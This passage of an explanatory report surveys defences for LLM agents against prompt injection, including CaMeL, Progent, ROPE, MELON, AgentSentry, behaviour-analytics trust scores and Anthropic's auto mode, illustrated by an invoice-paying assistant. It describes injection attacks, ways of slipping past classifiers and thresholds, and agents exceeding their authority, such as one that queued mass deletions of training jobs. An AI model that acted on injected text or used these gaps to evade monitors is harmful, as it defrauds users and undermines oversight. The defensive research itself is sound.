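Other proposals guide the design of an agent instead of checking its actions as it runs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, so developers should build narrower ones. Under all of its patterns, once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action. For example, an agent can fix its list of actions before it reads anything from outside. CaMeL is an elaborate version of that pattern.

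Meta's rule of two is coarser, because it limits the powers of the agent as a whole and doesn't track individual values or check individual calls. To satisfy it without having a person approve the agent's work, the company could split the accounts assistant into two agents. One would read the invoices without access to the company's records or bank account, and the other would make the payments without reading anything written by outsiders. The first would have to send the second only a supplier number and an amount, because a free-text summary could include the hostile line.

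A developer can apply the rule early, with little more than a list of the agent's tools and data sources. But the rule doesn't make the agent's remaining powers harmless. An agent that reads invoices and private records but can't send anything outside the company could still give the bookkeeper a false list of payments to make.

### Legitimate work that the rules block

*AgentDyn* reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after it starts, which favours systems that restrict an agent according to the user's request. AgentDojo's emails and files also contain few instructions that the agent should follow, such as a request to log in before checking out, whereas real ones contain many. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* include such instructions and require replanning. They average about seven steps, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools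 available.

For the accounts assistant, a helpful instruction might be a supplier's note that the full invoice is in a shared folder. CaMeL's planner would have written its program before the email was opened, so the program would have no step for fetching the invoice. Progent can add permissions during a task, but the model that writes its policies is less likely to choose the right permissions when there are more tools.

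Newer systems try to preserve this flexibility. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent change its plan but checks where sensitive inputs, such as a payee's account number, came from. Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and other trusted information and chooses a rule for each sensitive input. The rule might require an account number to appear in the request, in a message from an authenticated sender the user named, or in the user's protected records. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. The assistant could follow the supplier's note to the shared folder, but could not pay an account whose number appeared only there.

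ROPE also has to check anything the agent writes to the protected records. Otherwise an attacker could get around it by having the agent first change the supplier's bank details and then pay the account "on file".

In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had GPT-5 repeatedly rewrite the software around an agent, and kept versions that resisted attacks without completing fewer tasks. They also reran several existing defences on *AgentDyn*, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model. The table gives some of their results; the attack success rates cover 560 test cases.

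| Protection | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 36.1% | 50.4% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 5.0% | 10.2% | 11.8% |
| ROPE | 30.0% | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Software rewritten by GPT-5 | 46.7% | 39.1% | 3.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. This is close to its worst case, since every task required replanning, while AgentDojo is close to its best case. Paying invoices the same way each month is probably more like the tasks in AgentDojo, but an assistant that handles whatever arrives in a mailbox would lose far more of its usefulness.

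The other rows need some caution, because researchers usually get the best results from the system they built themselves. Ma and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *AgentDyn*, reported that ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks without attacks and had an attack success rate of 0.3%. In the rerun, it completed fewer tasks and more attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues' own software did best in the table, but they developed it using results from *AgentDyn*, and it lacks the kind of guarantee that CaMeL offers. Their Progent results also look doubtful. With a different model, they recorded successful attacks in 510 of 560 cases with Progent, compared with 180 for the unprotected agent. A filter on tool calls seems unlikely to have caused such an increase, so the set-up or the scoring may have been faulty.

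Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, report a much smaller loss of utility: at most three percentage points across full benchmarks. Immediately before each call, PACE checks where the data came from and whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. However, the version they tested can restore a call that one check has blocked if the other authorises it, and can alter a call without checking the final form again. A stricter version carries the full guarantee, but they did not measure its utility.

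Better models may reduce the cost as well, as o1 did for FIDES, but they can't recover work that the policy itself forbids.

### Agents that use a command line

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) report the least favourable results for this approach in *INFUSE*, a benchmark in which agents do software work, such as debugging and deployment, through a command line. They adapted CaMeL and Progent to this setting and tested both with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each.

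In nine of the ten comparisons, the attack success rate was not distinguishable from that of an unprotected agent. In the tenth, Progent appeared to raise the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 6.5% to 27.1%. Progent also cut utility by between 64% and 75% on three of the four models with utility measurements. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for instance, utility fell from 71.5% to 25.5%. The CaMeL-style control usually reduced utility less, though GPT-4o-mini's still fell from 54.0% to 31.5%.

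Training did better in the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded 55% less often against the smaller Meta-SecAlign model than against the Llama model it was based on, and 74% less often against the larger one.

These results are weaker evidence about the original systems than they seem. Progent's rules apply to named tools with well-defined inputs. The agents in INFUSE had only a command line, which can do almost anything, so Nguyen and colleagues had to split each command into parts and compare them with a list of permitted operations. Their CaMeL-style control kept the idea of a policy based only on the user's request, but left out the interpreter and the quarantined model. They say their findings apply to these adaptations and not to every version of CaMeL or Progent.

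The scoring may also have hidden some of the benefit. A language model judged an attack successful if the injection influenced the agent's actions or decisions. The guidelines for human reviewers counted even a failed attempt to follow the injection as a successful attack. An agent that tried to run a harmful command could therefore count as compromised even if Progent blocked it.

INFUSE nevertheless shows that coding agents are hard to restrict, because they often need a command line. A rule that allows payments only to accounts on file is easy to write and check, but it is much harder to write one that allows every command a programmer might need and none that an attacker could use.

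### Harm through permitted actions

Even a correct policy allows some harmful actions. The accounts assistant must be able to pay the amount on an invoice, so an inflated amount can pass every check on the account number. The quarantined model might also return the wrong supplier's name, and the company would then pay a real supplier money it did not owe. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. The agent's tool calls are all legitimate, but its user gets a useless answer.

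Shi and colleagues place such attacks outside Progent's scope, along with any that affect only what the agent writes to its user. They left two AgentDojo attacks out of their tests because the attacker's aim was to make the agent recommend a different hotel. They argue that an attacker who controls the hotel's listing could simply falsify it, and that a person would be fooled too.

This is a reasonable answer for the invoice with an inflated amount, which a company can treat as ordinary fraud by requiring a matching purchase order or capping the size of a payment. Progent could enforce the cap as another rule. These measures limit the loss even if nobody detects the injection. They give less protection to a user who acts on a false summary, because the agent may have made no forbidden tool call.

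Labels on data can prevent some misuse of permitted tools. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, studied outsiders who extract private information through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. In one attack, the outsider invites the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. Writing to the document is a normal action, so defences that rely on the model to notice a request for private data often fail. The researchers' system, FlowSeal, instead checks whose data each write or share would reveal. It reduced the leak rate in this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. Part of the check still depends on a language model, which compares the proposed text with the protected records but does not see the conversation with the outsider.

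### Several agents working together

Restrictions that protect one agent may not protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinator could ask one agent to query a database and another to send emails and Slack messages. They planted an instruction in the database to email job applicants' details to an outsider, then asked the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of the applicants on Slack. The system sent the Slack message and also emailed the details to the outsider.

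The coordinator and the database agent both followed their original plans. But the coordinator included the summary, which contained the planted instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step to send the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues show more generally that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately cannot guarantee the integrity of a group's overall plan if any of the group's tools returns untrusted data.

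Multi-CaMeL is designed to close the gap left between agents when each has its own copy of CaMeL. It sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The receiving agent's planner receives only the instructions, and the data keeps its record of where it came from. On a version of AgentDojo for several agents, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The low rate with separate copies suggests that few of the benchmark's attacks exploit the gap, so it doesn't show that the gap is safe. Multi-CaMeL reduced utility, but generally by less with more capable models.

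Progent can also avoid the problem by applying a single policy to the whole group's tool calls. Shi and colleagues tested this on a coordinator and six specialised agents, and it stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had previously succeeded. A single policy works best when all the agents serve the same user. If they belong to different companies, there may be no one who can set a policy for all of them, and each company has to decide how far to trust what the others' agents send.

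## The case for watching the behaviour of users and agents

Suppose a thief signs in with the bookkeeper's password and tells the accounts assistant to pay a new supplier. A model trained to resist injections would probably obey, because the instruction comes from its user. CaMeL would probably allow the payment too, because the company's policy accepts account numbers from the bookkeeper. The only sign of trouble is that the bookkeeper has never made a request like this before, or signed in at three in the morning from another country, as the thief just did.

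Supporters of the third view look for such departures from usual behaviour. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) calls this the only way to detect an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. Access limits can reduce what the attacker steals, but they won't reveal the attack.

### From logs to a trust score

According to Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?*, behaviour analytics software collects records of sign-ins, locations and data access, along with logs from servers and network devices. It uses these to build a baseline for each user and device, which it keeps updating, and to estimate how likely each one is to take a particular action. It also compares users with their peers and with the whole organisation. When behaviour departs far enough from the baseline, the software alerts the security operations centre, the team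 that decides whether to investigate.

The simplest baseline in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* is a record of what each account has connected to before, plus its usual volume of activity. Another summarises each hour as a set of numbers, such as how many actions the account took, how many the system refused and how much data the account moved, and flags hours that look unlike the rest. A third learns which action usually follows which.

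A simplified formula, not taken from any product, shows how such signals become a score. Suppose the baseline covers *N* days, and the agent took a certain kind of action on *n* of them. The estimated probability *p* that it will do so on a given day, and the surprise *s* if it does, are:

*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*N* + 2)  and  *s* = −log₂ *p*

The added 1 and 2 stop *p* from being zero for actions the agent has never taken. The risk score *R* on day *t* is half the previous day's score plus the surprise of everything the agent has done today:

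*R*ₜ = ½*R*ₜ₋₁ + Σ*s*

The table applies this to an accounts assistant with a 62-day baseline.

| Action | Days on which it occurred | *p* | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open invoices | 62 | 63/64 | 0.02 |
| Pay an account for the first time | 7 | 8/64 | 3 |
| Edit a supplier's record | 0 | 1/64 | 6 |

The hostile invoice makes the assistant edit a record and then pay an unfamiliar account, raising the assistant's risk score from about zero to 9. If the alarm threshold is 8, the two actions together set off the alarm, though neither would alone. As Microsoft also stresses, several anomalies at different stages of a possible attack are more worrying than a single one, which is often innocent.

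The company could turn risk into a trust score by starting at 100 and subtracting five points for each point of risk. It might require a trust score of 30 to read the mailbox and 60 to make payments. Editing the record lowers the assistant's trust to 70, and the attempted payment would lower it to 55, so the assistant could still read invoices but not pay them. This only helps if the software scores the payment before the money leaves, because software that reads the logs afterwards would raise the same alarm too late.

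The risk score halves each day. This *decay* keeps old unusual behaviour from counting against the assistant forever, but it also reduces the weight of real attacks. If nobody investigates, the score falls to 4.5 the next day. A second attempt at the same payment would raise it only to 7.5, leaving a trust score of 62.5, and the payment would go through.

The choice of peer group also affects the score. Suppose the company compares the assistant with its human accounts staff, who edit supplier records on one day in four. Averaging that probability with the assistant's own gives about 0.13, which cuts the surprise from 6 to 2.9. The attack would then score 5.9 and raise no alarm. Other agents doing the same job would make a better comparison.

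Companies can use trust scores within a *zero-trust architecture*, in which nobody gets access just for being inside the company's network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Gambo and Almulhem, 2025) contrasts this with older systems that might trust a user for a whole session after one sign-in. Under zero trust, a policy engine uses activity logs and other information to grant, deny or restrict each request, and a separate checkpoint enforces the decision.

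In *Agentic-ZTA*, Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) built a version in which AI agents do the scoring. Up to eight agents assess a request, each giving a trust score and a confidence level. The system averages the scores, weighted by confidence, and compares the result with a threshold for the part of the network the user wants to reach. The agents responsible for identity, certificates and known threats can each refuse a request outright. The system rechecks trust while a session is open instead of using decay. Roy and colleagues report 95.0% accuracy on access-control scenarios in their own testbed. The weights depend on the language models' self-reported confidence, which may not match their accuracy.

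### Watching the people who instruct an agent

Monitoring users can expose stolen accounts and people who try to deceive an agent. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a July 2026 white paper from Exabeam, which sells monitoring software, describes an attacker who takes over an employee's ChatGPT account and works through the internal documents uploaded to it. The warning signs include a jump in the number of prompts, unfamiliar locations and prompts that repeatedly trigger the platform's safety controls. Someone trying to trick an agent may show different signs, such as repeated injection attempts or requests to see the system prompt.

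Exabeam concedes that most of these signals mean little on their own, so its software groups them into a case when several occur within a set time and together exceed a risk threshold. The company's examples illustrate what it says the product can detect and are not records of real incidents.

*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) points out that users' habits change, so analysts who know the organisation have to keep adjusting the models of normal behaviour. A model trained on one company's staff rarely transfers directly to another, because roles and acceptable behaviour differ.

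User monitoring also doesn't detect the hostile invoice, because the bookkeeper signs in and makes the request as usual, and only the agent's behaviour changes.

### Watching the agent itself

To build a baseline for an agent, the company has to know which actions the agent took. Logs often record an agent's actions under an employee's name or a shared account. An agent may also use one credential for a database, another for email and a third for a code repository, and so look like three unrelated users. Exabeam recommends giving long-running agents their own accounts in the company's directory, as if they were employees, so that existing monitoring rules apply to them. Exabeam says that linking several credentials to one agent is still a research problem.

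Some agents run without the security team's knowledge. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) looks for programs that both communicate with a model service and act on the computer, for example by opening a command line. An ordinary chat program could produce the first sign alone, and a programmer at work could produce the second.

Software can keep baselines of normal behaviour for each user, each agent and the whole organisation. It can flag a user's first use of a new agent tool or an agent's access to data it has never needed before. It can also flag an abnormal number of AI requests across the organisation, which might reveal a problem spread across too many accounts to show up in any one of them.

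Exabeam says most of its baselines take about 14 days to form, though some rules need 7 or 28 days and others work immediately. An agent created for one job and deleted that afternoon never acquires a baseline of its own. *Hodoscope* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing groups of runs, such as two models' attempts at the same tasks, instead of one agent's past and present behaviour. It summarises every tool call and highlights the kinds that are much more common in one group than another, so nobody has to specify in advance what misbehaviour looks like.

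How well baselines work depends on how regularly agents behave. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues argue in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) that agents are in some respects more predictable than people because they follow programmed objectives, though they may also be better at evading detection. Their paper proposes a design and does not measure how regular agents are. Exabeam warns that two runs of the same workflow can produce completely different sequences of actions. Its chief AI officer, Steve Wilson, nevertheless argues in SiliconANGLE's *Exabeam targets AI agent risk with connected, AI-driven security workflows* (2026) that security teams need to understand "what normal behavior looks like for agents". An assistant that pays invoices every month probably has a stable routine, while one that handles whatever arrives in a mailbox may not.

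The order of an agent's tool calls can be more informative than their number. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) represents each run as a sequence of letters: X for looking at something new, P for planning, V for checking earlier work and E for everything else, including changes to files and records. This makes runs easy to compare but loses a lot of detail. For example, paying a supplier and changing the supplier's bank details would both be E.

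An agent's own log may also be incomplete, since it contains only what the agent reports about itself. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that runs the agent in an isolated environment and records the system calls and network traffic of every program it starts. In the paper's own evaluation, the system flagged four of five categories of attack without false alerts. It also found activity unrelated to the task even in 18% of the runs that passed all their tests.

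### Looking for unusual tool calls

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) separates detectors that look for signals such as an odd order of steps from those that check an agent's actions against its task. A detector of the first kind can work without information about why the agent acted. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built one that learns from records of normal tool calls. It collects these records at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so it needs no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning.

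TraceAegis first arranges the tools in levels according to the order in which the agent normally uses them. Tools on the same level can run in any order. TraceAegis then splits past runs into short chains of calls, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each chain normally occurs. For each new run, TraceAegis checks whether the run's chains have appeared before and, if they have, whether the usual conditions hold.

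For the accounts assistant, a normal chain might be opening an invoice, looking up the supplier and paying the account on file. Editing the supplier's record would create a new chain and fail the first check. Paying a supplier other than the one named on the invoice would pass the first check but fail the second.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments and another that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. They generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. On the purchasing agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B detected 93.3% of abnormal runs with TraceAegis and 49.0% without it.

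Judging by the published scores, the test included about as many normal runs as abnormal ones, and TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 6% of the normal runs. The result depended heavily on the language model. With Google's smaller Gemma 3, TraceAegis detected 71.3% of the abnormal runs and wrongly flagged about 22% of the normal ones.

TraceAegis was also tested on an agent that a technology company used to find software vulnerabilities. The company's testers created 140 attacks that disrupted the agent's sequence of actions, and TraceAegis caught 132 of them (94.3%). In one attack, hidden text in a configuration file made the agent write its report before it had finished checking its findings.

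These tests support one of the main arguments for monitoring, that it can catch attacks nobody has seen before. TraceAegis learns from normal runs, so its designers did not have to list the attacks it should recognise. But both benchmark agents followed fixed workflows, where departures from routine are easier to spot than in open-ended work.

### Finding out what caused a tool call

An unusual action may be what the user wants, so TraceAegis may raise a false alarm the first time the bookkeeper asks the assistant to correct a supplier's record. An attacker's goal can also look routine, such as paying a regular supplier's bill a second time. Some detectors therefore test whether a tool call depends on the user's request or on something the agent has read.

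*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) detects manipulation by running the agent's model a second time without the user's request. The second run receives everything the agent has read so far, with instructions to summarise that material and carry out any instructions it contains. If the two runs produce similar tool calls, MELON attributes the call to the material and stops the agent before it acts.

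With the hostile invoice, both runs would probably try to edit the supplier's record, so MELON would raise an alarm. Only the original run includes the bookkeeper's request to pay the invoices, so a normal payment should have no match in the other run.

The second run often reaches the attacker's goal sooner because it has no user task to do first. MELON therefore stores all the second run's tool calls and compares each new call in the original run with the whole list. It also ignores the text the model writes between calls. In a test with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's strongest attack, including that text in the comparison raised the attack success rate from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs could describe the same harmful action in different words.

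Across four types of attack on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average attack success rate against GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%. Utility without attacks fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. Combining MELON with repeating the user's request after each tool call raised utility to 76.3%, with an attack success rate of 0.32%.

MELON wrongly flagged 9 of the 97 harmless tasks (9.28%). All nine required the agent to find instructions elsewhere and carry them out, for example by completing every item on an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since the user has not checked the instructions. That is a fair warning, but MELON would still stop the agent at a company whose staff work this way.

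A classifier that looked for suspicious text flagged 61.86% of the harmless tasks. MELON instead examines how the text affects the agent's actions, so an attacker can't defeat it just by choosing less suspicious wording.

The paper's full title calls MELON "provable", but the proof covers a version that combines many second runs, each with a different neutral instruction. The proof shows that errors become exponentially rarer as runs are added, provided the runs make mistakes independently. Runs of the same model on the same invoice may well make the same mistakes, which would weaken the guarantee. The main tests used a single second run, which already roughly doubles the cost of using the model.

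Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON. In nearly three quarters of them, the attacker succeeded through what the agent told the user, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON checks only tool calls, so it could not catch these.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, keep the user's request and change the material instead. Each time a tool returns a result, AgentSentry reruns the model's next step in several ways without carrying out any of the proposed actions:

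1. It asks the model whether the new material tries to direct the agent, and to quote any passages that do.
2. Ordinary software removes those passages and leaves the rest.
3. The model receives the user's original request again, this time with the cleaned material.

If the agent's proposed tool call disappears at the third step, the call probably depended on the passages the software removed. AgentSentry also checks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results, because some injections take effect slowly. When AgentSentry detects that an injection has taken over the agent, it drops the proposed call and lets the agent continue with the cleaned material, whereas MELON stops the agent.

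In one test case, the user wanted to schedule a lunch, and a hostile calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an outsider. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and then creating the lunch event, and it still proposed both with the hostile text removed. It next proposed reading the unread email, but didn't propose this with the hostile text removed. AgentSentry blocked that call, and the agent finished scheduling the lunch.

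Zhang and colleagues ran 949 AgentDojo attacks against each of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Without protection, the average success rates across three types of attack were between 26% and 39%. With AgentSentry, no attack succeeded, though the true rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.4%. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in two to five of the 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model.

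On AgentDojo's office tasks, Qwen3-Max completed 92.3% of its work under attack when the full AgentSentry system let it continue after an alarm, but only 55.4% with a version that stopped at each alarm. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and used about two and a half times as much text.

Its designers also reran the other detectors with the same models. MELON intervened in 14% to 24% of the harmless tasks and TraceAegis in 34% to 36%, both much higher rates than in their own designers' tests. AgentDojo's tasks are varied, so TraceAegis probably has little routine behaviour to learn from.

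AgentSentry was less reliable on longer tasks, where a hostile instruction might take effect many steps after the agent read it. In these tests, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded (11.5%), and AgentSentry intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks.

None of these three detectors requires changing the agent's model, so a company that rents its model from an AI laboratory can add them if it controls the software that runs the agent or, for TraceAegis, can record the tool calls. Rerunning the model does not help against stolen passwords. If a thief signs in as the bookkeeper and asks for a payment, MELON and AgentSentry will correctly trace the payment to the user's request and allow it. Only a baseline of the bookkeeper's own behaviour, or of the payments the assistant usually makes, could show that something was wrong.

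AgentSentry can also miss lies that contain no instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested it against 19 of their own attacks designed to evade it, all of which worked on the unprotected agent. Two succeeded, both by presenting a false recipient as an ordinary fact. An invoice could similarly list the attacker's bank account as the supplier's. AgentSentry might let the payment through because there is no command to remove, but a rule that accepts account numbers only from the company's records would block it.

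## The case for automatic blocking and response

An alert doesn't stop an attack until someone acts on it. A hijacked AI accounts assistant can change a supplier's record and pay the attacker within seconds, while an analyst may not open the alert for many minutes. Supporters of automated response therefore want software to act before an analyst does.

Suppose a hijacked assistant makes a payment every ten seconds. A security operations centre that takes 20 minutes to stop it lets 120 payments through, while software that stops it within ten seconds lets through only one or two. *PHOENI2X* (Fysarakis, Lekidis and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for protecting energy companies, railways and other essential services. The paper also links earlier response to less damage, though as a reasonable assumption and not a measured result.

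Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company. During a long session, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Software flagged the commands before they ran. Nothing suggests an attacker was behind them, but a hijacked agent could do the same damage just as fast.

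### From alarm to recovery

Security teams write down their response procedures in *playbooks*. Fysarakis and colleagues propose encoding each playbook as a sequence of basic actions, such as adding a rule to a firewall, so that software can run it. Companies sell software of this kind as SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response). A playbook for the accounts assistant might have these steps:

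1. Detect: the assistant's risk score passes the alarm threshold after it edits a supplier's record and tries to pay the new account.
2. Gather context: the software looks up who gave the assistant its task, which invoices it opened and when the supplier's record last changed.
3. Decide: if the payment exceeds $1,000 and the account is less than a day old, the software treats the assistant as hijacked. Otherwise it sends the alert to an analyst.
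4. Contain: the software holds the payment and withdraws the assistant's access to the bank and the supplier records.
5. Restore: the software puts back the old bank details and removes the invoice from the mailbox. Once an analyst agrees, it gives the assistant its access back.

The last step matters as much as the fourth, because holding the payment would still leave the false bank details on file.

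A fixed playbook does the same thing every time, so staff can test it in advance. Fysarakis and colleagues propose rehearsing playbooks in a simulated copy of the organisation's systems. But a playbook covers only the cases its author foresaw. An attacker who asks for $900 would get past the third step here, and the alert would wait for an analyst.

Some security teams want an AI agent to run the response instead. After the same alarm, the agent could choose what to check next. It might open the invoice, find the hostile line, search other mailboxes for the same text and discover that a second assistant has read it too. It could then hold payments from both assistants, including the one for $900, and write up the case for an analyst.

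This flexibility makes the agent's decisions harder to predict and test. The agent also has to read text written by the attacker, so it could become a target itself. A company can reduce this risk by limiting the agent to actions in existing playbooks. A deceived agent could then pick the wrong action but not invent a new one.

### How hard to respond

Responses range from asking for confirmation to shutting the agent down. The table shows how four of them would affect the accounts assistant.

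| Response | Effect on the assistant | What the attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The payment waits until the bookkeeper confirms it or signs in again | Succeed if the bookkeeper approves without looking |
| Block one call | The payment fails, but the assistant carries on | Get the assistant to try another route |
| Revoke a credential | The assistant loses access to the bank but can still read invoices | Misuse the assistant's other credentials |
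| Stop the agent | All its work ends | Benefit from changes already made, such as a false supplier record |

The best choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let *p* be that probability, *L* the loss that a response prevents if the alarm is real, and *C* the cost of the disruption if it is false. The response is worth making when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

In the earlier example of a detector that raised 109 alarms, nine were for real attacks, so *p* was about 8%. Suppose a fraudulent payment costs the company $5,000. It costs $5 in staff time to hold a payment while the bookkeeper checks it, so holding it is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1%. Stopping the assistant at the end of the month costs $1,000 in late fees and extra work, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above 17%. The company should hold the payment but leave the assistant running. A second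 suspicious payment would make a hijacking more likely and might justify stopping the assistant.

A company can also give the software more authority over some actions than others. It might let the software hold payments immediately, because an analyst can easily release them, but allow it only to recommend shutting down an agent that many people depend on.

### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *auto mode* relies mainly on warnings and blocking individual tool calls. The company first built it for Claude Code, its coding agent, which otherwise asks the user's permission before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers, one for what the agent reads and one for what it does.

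In the first layer, a detector called a *probe* scans everything that tools return, such as files, web pages and command output. If a passage looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning to the model to distrust the passage and go back to the user's request. The passage stays in the context, so the model could still follow it.

In the second layer, a classifier decides whether a tool call may run. Calls that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip this check. Edits to files in the project folder also skip it, because users can normally undo them. Shell commands, web requests and most other calls go to the classifier, which is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the original version). For its first, one-word answer, the classifier is instructed to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it looks at the same evidence again, reasoning in writing,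 and confirms or lifts the block.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' results or the agent's explanations. Hostile text on a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent can't use its explanations to influence it. If the agent followed instructions in a file to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier would receive the attempt to send them, but not the file's instructions, and would find no such request in the user's messages.

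Without the results, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. For the accounts assistant, it would receive the account number on a payment but not whether the number came from the supplier records or the invoice, which CaMeL tracks. Anthropic tried giving the classifier the results and explanations as well, but this made it worse at detecting actions that went beyond the user's request. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

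The classifier starts with more than 20 rules about what to block, including irreversible deletions, switching off logs and sending internal data to outsiders. A company can add rules and list the services it trusts. By August 2026, Anthropic had also made auto mode block some actions, such as sending secrets outside, even if the user asks for them.

When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode asks a person to decide, or ends the session if nobody is available.

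Auto mode also checks work that one agent passes to another. The second agent treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from a user, a weakness that Peters-Gill and colleagues also found in systems with a separate CaMeL for each agent. The classifier therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over. It then reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back to the first, and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

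### Attack success with safeguards on

Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 reports attack success rates without and with these protections. Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded without the protections, then with them, followed by the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used written reasoning.

| Model | Browsing, auto mode (129 scenarios) | Coding, probes only (40 scenarios) | Computer use, probes only (14 scenarios) |
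|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% (81 → 1) | 7.03% → 2.09% (23 → 15) | 7.14% → 5.11% (7 → 8) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% (11 → 0) | 0.56% → 0.18% (13 → 4) | 0.54% → 0.25% (1 → 1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% (9 → 0) | 0.31% → 0.09% (7 → 5) | 2.25% → 1.46% (4 → 4) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% → 0% (71 → 0) | 0.45% → 0.41% (8 → 11) | 0.82% → 0.46% (4 → 3) |

In browsing, the models were nearly equally safe with auto mode on. Only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with auto mode, a lower rate than for any of the models without it. Even if no attempt succeeds in 129 scenarios, up to about 2% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

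The comparison overstates what a customer gains by switching auto mode on. The test ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that always uses probes, but the probes were switched off for the results without safeguards. Anthropic also does not say whether the attackers could practise against auto mode.

Probes alone did much less. They cut successful coding attacks on Opus 4.8 by about 70%, but 15 of the 40 scenarios were still vulnerable. When the agent operated a computer through the screen, probes reduced the share of successful attempts but hardly changed the number of vulnerable scenarios. They brought no clear gain for Opus 5 without written reasoning, where 11 of 2,800 attempts succeeded before probes were added and 12 after. For the older Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the chance of a breach within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The July tests of coding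 and computer use did not include auto mode's classifier, so they don't show whether it would have stopped the remaining attacks.

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, but only about two of 2,160 attempts had succeeded without it, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are better evidence on automatic review in general. Auto-review, a similar feature in Codex, cut the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version.

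### False alarms and missed actions

A blocking system has to let ordinary work through, or users will switch it off. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. The quick first check would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 harmless calls is wrongly blocked about twice, and each time it usually only has to retry.

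The second look also let more dangerous actions through. The miss rate rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far while trying to help. With so few real examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

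BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports much worse results from a stress test of 128 scenarios, which varied factors such as how many objects an action could affect and how sensitive the environment was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 harmless actions (19.8%).

The published rates imply that the classifier reviewed and allowed 64 of the 115 missed actions, and that the other 51 never reached it because auto mode lets those kinds of action through unchecked. If the company kept its supplier records in a file in the project folder, for example, auto mode would let the accounts assistant change the bank details without a check. The test was deliberately difficult, so 81% does not predict everyday performance, but 17% may be too optimistic for a company whose staff give their agents vague instructions.

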